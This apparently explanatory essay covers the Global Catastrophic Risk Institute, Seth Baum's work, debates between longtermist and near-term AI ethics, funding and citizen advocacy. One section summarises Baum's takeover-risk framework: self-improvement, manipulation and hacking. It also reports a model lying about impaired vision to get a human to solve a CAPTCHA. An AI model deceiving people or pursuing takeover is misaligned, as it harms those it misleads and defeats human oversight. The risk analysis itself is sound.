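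With 10^16 future people, a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all counts for as much as 10 billion lives, which is more than everyone alive today, so it outweighs any present harm. Human rights fit into this calculation even less well, because believing in them means holding that a large enough benefit elsewhere does not justify violating them, and the calculation has no place for such a rule. Loi and colleagues conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

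Loi and colleagues also doubt the probabilities, which come from asking experts for personal judgements about something unprecedented. Longtermists may also overlook dangers with complicated causes. If governments and companies violate people's rights, democracy may weaken, countries may stop coordinating, and society may become unable to deal with threats to its existence. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilization as misaligned AI, although they say it would take empirical research to show that longtermists are biased against such risks.

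The camps compete most directly for research money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Money spent on alignment can't also fund near-term work such as AlgorithmWatch's checks on whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation protect regional candidates. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cites limited research resources as a reason to address more urgent harms first. The competition may be less severe than it looks, since a donor who funds alignment to prevent extinction might otherwise fund work on pandemics or nuclear war rather than near-term AI harms.

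Competition for attention is harder to demonstrate. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post by someone who wants more attention for catastrophic risk, examines 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI. Fewer than 1 percent explicitly mention existential risks, and one mentions "takeover". Discussion of extinction had not crowded out other subjects there, though it may get more attention in Washington or Silicon Valley.

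The objection applies to GCRI's own theory, because Baum and Barrett count far-future welfare in full and end up with infinite values. It is weaker against the reconciliation, which only requires each camp to support measures it already wants. Both camps are concerned about concentrated power. Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that too few people are paying attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians hold on to power. AlgorithmWatch also works on imbalances of power. The Future of Life Institute, which Baum had classed with the futurists, now has projects with broad names such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but the names alone don't show that both camps are working together.

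Even with shared measures, a funder must still decide how to divide a budget between alignment and accountability. Baum avoids that question in his paper, and Loi and colleagues are right that a longtermist calculation would predetermine the answer.

### Baum's test for an AI takeover

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began to ask whether an existing AI system might take over. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, drew on earlier theory for seven characteristics that an AI system may need to cause such a catastrophe:

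1. It can increase its own intelligence.
2. It can plan towards distant goals against intelligent opponents.
3. It can manipulate people and institutions.
4. It can hack computer systems.
5. It can develop new technologies by itself.
6. It can do economically productive work that strengthens its position.
7. It has goals that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe.

Baum's formula multiplies the probability that an AI could take over, which depends on the first six, by the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results, which depends on the seventh. He did not multiply the probabilities of the six abilities together, because the abilities affect one another. An AI that can manipulate people, for instance, could trick someone into helping it hack a computer. He put no numbers into the formula because he considered the theory too uncertain.

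The language models of the time showed some ability in all six areas, but Baum found large gaps between what they could do and what a takeover might require. Planning was the most prominent weakness. GPT-4, a leading model, struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. Models did better at manipulation. In one case, a model asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have impaired vision.

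Baum left the seventh characteristic open. A model designed to predict text might try to use the whole world's resources to improve its predictions, or it might not represent a world outside its text at all. He now states on his website that the models of 2024 fell short on all seven, a firmer claim than he made in the paper. There he rated the probability that they could take over as low, "perhaps very low". That finding applies only to the models he studied, not to those of late 2026.

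Baum drew modest policy conclusions. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide moratorium on new large language models, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. Baum replied that some of the countries developing AI have nuclear weapons, so a policy meant to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. He preferred watching for warning signs and halting research if they appeared. As in his 2018 paper, he also recommended measures that help with many AI problems at once, such as stronger institutions for overseeing the technology.

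Baum remained sceptical of an imminent AI takeover in his later commentaries. In April 2025 he based his doubts on the "bags of heuristics" theory that language models rely on many rules of thumb rather than a general understanding of the world. In April 2026 he described the past year's progress as mixed and set out a strategy for a difficult political climate in the United States. In July 2026 he wrote about recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the American response. On his website that month he called an imminent takeover unlikely but said there was "some worrying uncertainty".

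### What remains of the distinction

Baum wrote in the 2024 paper that it would be a much bigger concern if existing language models were doing most of the cutting-edge research on language models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since forecast AI capable of such research in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026. All of its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

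In a summary of the 2018 paper for non-specialists, Baum defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or could be built within a few years. If the forecast is right, the AI that futurists worry about is now near-term AI. Some of them already describe it this way. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors on the 2016 paper about accidents, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

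Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions. The two about time now divide the camps much less than they did, but the other two still divide them. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, grants that extinction would be an enormous loss, but argues that more mundane harms are far more likely and that "AI" is too vague a name for the hazard. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, so measurement cannot settle the disagreement.

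Shorter timelines weaken part of AlgorithmWatch's case. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years can want to prevent it for the sake of people alive now, without counting future generations. Its complaint that the probabilities are personal judgements is as strong as before.

They are also a problem for Baum's plan to start with near-term norms and let them carry over. He expected presentists who cared about society to turn to advanced AI as it came closer, and neither Benthall nor AlgorithmWatch has made it the priority. Both may yet do so, but if the forecasters are right, norms have little time left to spread through a profession. Baum's proposal to put AI experts into government depends less on slow changes of opinion, because officials who already understand the technology could start work on a new danger as soon as they recognized it.

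## Field-building, money and the turn to citizens, 2018 to 2026

Baum's plans for AI and the other risks needed far more people than GCRI could employ. In 2019 GCRI began an annual Advising and Collaboration Program, open to anyone who wanted to work on global catastrophic risk. This is field-building, which gives a research area people, money, shared methods and institutions. Baum explained in *AMA*, a December 2021 question session on the effective altruism forum, that GCRI could not take all the necessary actions on its own, so it supported the wider community working on the risks.

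### Advice for anyone who wrote in

People only had to send a short email to take part, and GCRI advertised "practically no barrier to entry". In 2021 it asked them to describe their background and interests, say what they hoped to gain and attach a CV. They could also suggest ways to contribute to GCRI's projects. Staff then talked with the applicants and introduced some of them to people in GCRI's professional networks. Baum thought contacts were often what newcomers lacked most, and an institute can make introductions for almost no money.

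The programme covered various subjects, though some years had themes. GCRI's *August 2023 Newsletter* (2023) lists five for that year: diversity and inclusion, AI governance, AI politics, public scholarship, and students and people early in their careers.

In *Bio*, Baum puts the total at more than 300 people over seven years, or a little over 40 a year. The 2024 round was smaller, with staff speaking with 23 people and making 16 introductions, according to GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). GCRI also named three of its collaborators as fellows. One was working on peace and East Asia, another on links with the insurance industry and undergraduate teaching, and the third on building the field in Africa.

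These numbers measure only contact, and don't show how many of the 300 went on to work on catastrophic risk or how many would have done so anyway. The programme may still have been good value because it required little besides staff time, but GCRI had very little staff time left by 2024.

### Whose outlook shapes the field

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk had recruited many people but was still dominated by one way of thinking, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". It combines longtermism, transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to transform themselves) and total utilitarianism (the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of wellbeing).

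Cremer and Kemp object that most people do not share these values and that the field's vague definitions hide them. For instance, nobody can say what would destroy humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They also worry that the research could increase other sources of catastrophic risk. They want a wider range of methods and more democratic deliberation. They would also separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of whether humanity should continue to exist.

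In March 2022, GCRI published its own statement on pluralism, which called for considering a range of views and offered to support "a pluralistic field of global catastrophic risk". The statement accompanied a book chapter by Andrea Owe, a GCRI researcher, who argues that living beings have moral value partly through the ecosystems they belong to. According to the summary in GCRI's *Greening the Universe*, the chapter argues that humanity should avoid catastrophe so that it can one day spread flourishing ecosystems across the cosmos, on other planets or on astronomical bodies built for the purpose.

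Owe's argument assumes that value counts equally wherever and whenever it exists, and that people should aim for the best total outcome. Many longtermists reason from much the same principles, although Owe's ethics differs from the human-centred kind common in the field. Cremer and Kemp would probably consider this difference modest, because filling the universe with ecosystems is also a very ambitious technological project.

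A broader group took up the cause the next year. FHI and CSER held a four-day workshop in May 2023, and 18 participants afterwards signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). They argue that the evidence is too sparse to settle on one approach, so researchers should hedge by trying several. They add that a varied community can build wider political coalitions. They admit that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities.

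Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more detail. One asked for specific lists of which underrepresented approaches deserved another look and which should stay underrepresented. Another pointed out that everyone already thinks some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, so a general call for more diversity has no content until someone explains how to tell them apart.

Futerman replied that the vagueness was deliberate and meant to open a discussion, and gave examples of possible research. Researchers could study what makes societies vulnerable, trace how failures spread from one critical system to another, or develop a conservative political philosophy of existential risk based on Edmund Burke. These are real research projects, and they address the first critic's objection fairly well, but not the second's, because a funder with ten such proposals and money for three would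 still have no way to choose.

The statement was fairly concrete only about who should choose among approaches. Futerman and colleagues wanted the community as a whole to have the power to support different approaches, rather than "a few actors and funders". GCRI had itself often depended on a few funders.

### Who paid for GCRI

In 2015 Baum and Barrett won a grant to evaluate safe ways of developing artificial superintelligence. Baum records in *Updates* that the Future of Life Institute administered the grant and that the money came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. A year later Baum was mostly writing papers on AI under the grant.

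In December 2018 GCRI tried to raise $1.5 million to expand. The money would pay Baum, Barrett and their colleague Robert de Neufville for three years, with a little left over for growth. That came to $500,000 a year, more than three times its 2018 budget of around $140,000. GCRI already had $250,000, which would pay for Baum and de Neufville to work on AI in 2019. In 2018 it had published six research papers and briefed the United States Congress on AI and national security, with the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time workers. Baum asked forum readers for donations, ideas and criticism, but nobody commented on the post.

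In 2020, GCRI received another $250,000 for work on AI. Baum did not name the donor in his updates. GCRI also received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants largely on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of CSER. EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts the fund's support at nearly $450,000 over five rounds by June 2022. Spread over three years, that would be about $150,000 a year, slightly more than GCRI's total budget in 2018.

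GCRI belonged to no university and could choose its own research, but it was much less independent financially. In a December 2022 statement on the ethics of funding, it acknowledged that a large portion of its money came from a small number of large funders. Its known donors were also closely tied to the effective altruists and AI safety groups whose methods differed from GCRI's.

Depending on donors probably affected what GCRI studied. It had set out to compare all the risks, yet the 2015 grant and both of the $250,000 sums were for AI. Baum had said in 2013 that academic grants pulled FHI towards its funders' interests, and GCRI faced a similar pull without the support of a university. Donors could influence its agenda by funding one subject and not the others, but nothing in this record suggests that they dictated its conclusions.

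GCRI wrote the funding statement in response to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had briefly been a major funder of the field. GCRI disclosed that in March 2022 it had sent the fund a proposal, which the fund did not support. In September someone approached GCRI about another project with FTX money, and GCRI declined because the project was a poor fit. Its staff had never considered whether seeking money from FTX might be wrong.

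GCRI wrote that it had "dodged a bullet". If the proposal had succeeded, GCRI would have had to stop spending the money and prepare to return it, as some of its colleagues elsewhere were doing. It also thought it had missed warning signs. Cryptocurrency was volatile and associated with crime, and an earlier cryptocurrency donor to the field had faced criminal charges.

The statement discusses two other dangers. A donor with a bad reputation can improve it by giving to respectable causes, as the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein did by supporting scientists. A donor may also have an interest in the results, as fossil fuel companies do when they fund climate research.

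GCRI then committed to favour funders without such problems, scrutinize funders in proportion to the size of their gifts, refuse money that posed significant risks, and encourage high standards across the field. It had no precise formula for deciding when to refuse. That is understandable, but it leaves the decision to staff who may find it hard to turn down money when the institute has few alternatives and might not survive the loss of one large donor.

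### From five people to one

GCRI was largest in 2021 and 2022, when it had five team members. At the end of 2024 only Baum remained. The last to leave was Barrett, who had been director of research since GCRI's founding. He stayed in the field, taking a post at the National Risk Management Center, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, and remained a senior adviser to GCRI.

In the 2024 annual report, Baum attributed GCRI's small size to "a siloed environment" that was more interested in particular risks than in work across all of them. He also took full responsibility for the size and wrote that GCRI could have done a lot differently.

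The first explanation has some support, because GovAI, a research organization that concentrates on AI governance, was expanding while GCRI had one person left. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its most productive research year. That year GovAI took in its largest group of year-long visitors and tried out co-working space and networking events in a new London office. But interest in AI was growing everywhere, so GovAI's success supports the claim that AI attracted money more than the claim that work across risks could not.

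Governments have silos too. Most agencies deal with specific hazards, so a researcher with a finding about nuclear war, pandemics and food supplies together may have no obvious office to take it to. Much of the field's early research also examined one hazard at a time. Baum told the forum in 2021 that Gorm Shackelford and colleagues at CSER had compiled a bibliography and found a significant body of work, despite an older complaint that compared the amount of research on global catastrophe with the amount on dung beetles.

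Some funders were open to work across risks. Open Philanthropy had no strong view on whether such work was more or less effective than work on particular risks. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has a separate fund for climate change but also runs one for global catastrophic risks as a group. In 2025 that fund supported diplomatic channels, research and efforts to reduce the risks. It is only partial evidence of support for work across risks, because a fund can cover every risk by giving each grant to a specialist in one of them.

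FHI's history fits the silo explanation less well. FHI worked on many risks, yet it attracted money and staff for years and grew much larger than GCRI. It closed in April 2024 because of trouble with Oxford, whose philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising. GCRI had no university home, which at least spared it that danger.

The biggest problem with Baum's first explanation is timing, because the silos already existed when GCRI grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers in 2018 to a team of five. The silos alone can't explain why GCRI shrank after 2022, though they may explain why it never became large.

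Baum's second explanation is harder to test because he did not list his mistakes. He wrote that he had spent much of 2024 on "a lot of things that I should have done a long time ago", and that the results should become visible during 2025. That year GCRI launched a new website and a YouTube channel, and Baum started his own channel. He may have concluded that GCRI had spent too long writing for specialists. GCRI had already announced a shift towards public scholarship in its 2022 annual report, beginning with articles on New York's housing plans and a proposed motorway expansion in the region.

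Baum considered closing GCRI but decided that the world still needed an independent institute working across catastrophic risks. He continued to find collaborators outside the core team. In March 2026 GCRI published a symposium on world peace with contributions from outside experts. In August it published a report by Baum and four colleagues on how militaries affect catastrophic risk.

### Why Baum turned to citizens

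Baum's largest project of this period was a series of seven articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk, published between April 2025 and July 2026. He began it because he feared that the 2024 US election and the Trump administration had made both extreme catastrophe and the loss of American democracy more likely. As he read the research, he came to think that many of the problems were much older. He traces a lot of them to around the 1970s, when Americans started to become more individualistic, more tolerant of inequality and corruption, less active in civic life, and less willing to support government solutions to social problems.

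One of the articles is about how wealthy interests block good policy, and another is about research finding that many Americans consider the status quo already catastrophic. In a third, Baum proposes "democratic welfarism" to follow the New Deal and the free-market order that replaced it.

He also decided that his own profession was part of the problem. Risk experts usually give politically neutral advice to officials. Baum still thinks much of this advice was valuable, but it leaves citizens out of the decision, so there is no organized public to push back when officials later ignore the advice or do something dangerous. GCRI's 2018 briefings to Congress were advice of this kind, as were many of the early policy discussions Baum had been proudest of. He now wants experts to help citizens organize and campaign, and to use their technical knowledge to inform the campaigns' demands.

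This account of how expert advice weakens democracy is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much harm the advice did. Civic life may have declined for other reasons, with experts taking over a role that citizens had already given up. If so, citizens would not resume that role just because experts stopped briefing officials. Baum's proposal makes more sense as an addition to expert advice than as a replacement for it.

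As evidence that campaigning works, Baum cites the Americans across the country who organized in the 1980s for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. He credits them with helping to end the Cold War and says they may even have prevented a large nuclear war. Their share of the credit is difficult to estimate, because Soviet policy was changing at the same time under Mikhail Gorbachev and nobody can observe whether a war would have happened without them.

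His climate example is better because it compares two strategies within one movement. He writes that in the 2010s climate advocates failed with a narrow strategy aimed at insiders, then succeeded after they involved the grassroots. But other things also changed between the two attempts, including the price of clean energy. His most recent case, the opposition to data centres, shows that residents can obstruct a powerful industry, though it is too early to know whether they have made AI safer.

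Baum includes one example that counts against citizen advocacy, the opposition to nuclear power, which he considers harmful and blames on mistaken beliefs about the risks of different energy sources. If citizens can win when they are wrong, organizing them increases their power without necessarily reducing the risk. Whether it does reduce the risk depends on whether experts can persuade the public, and Baum's 2015 paper on the far future had explained how little most people care about distant catastrophes.

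Researchers outside GCRI have found broader evidence, though on a slightly different question. *Democracy and resilience* (Jehn, 2023) describes Peter Peregrine's study of how 33 societies responded to 22 catastrophic climate-related disasters. In related work on volcanic winters, Peregrine suggests that wider participation in decisions makes a society more flexible and so better able to adapt. He also points to social ties that lead people to help one another. *Democratic resilience*, a later forum post, reports that more participatory societies have tended to recover better from major catastrophes, and that democracies have generally managed recent crises better than other governments.

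This evidence is more systematic than Baum's handful of campaigns, but it concerns what societies do after a disaster. A society that recovers well from a volcanic eruption might still build dangerous weapons. Participation could also be a sign of something else that helps, such as trust or wealth.

In *Existential risk and equal political liberty* (2024), the political philosophers Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk and say that nobody currently knows which political systems would. They conclude that justice does not require democracy and that people have reason to experiment with other systems, including some undemocratic ones.

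Baum has too little evidence to refute them on the risk. But he treats the loss of American democracy as a fundamental threat in its own right, as he does extreme catastrophe, so he does not need to show that democracy is always the safest system. He still has to show that citizens' campaigns will reduce catastrophic risk more often than they increase it, and four American examples, one of which he considers harmful, are not enough.
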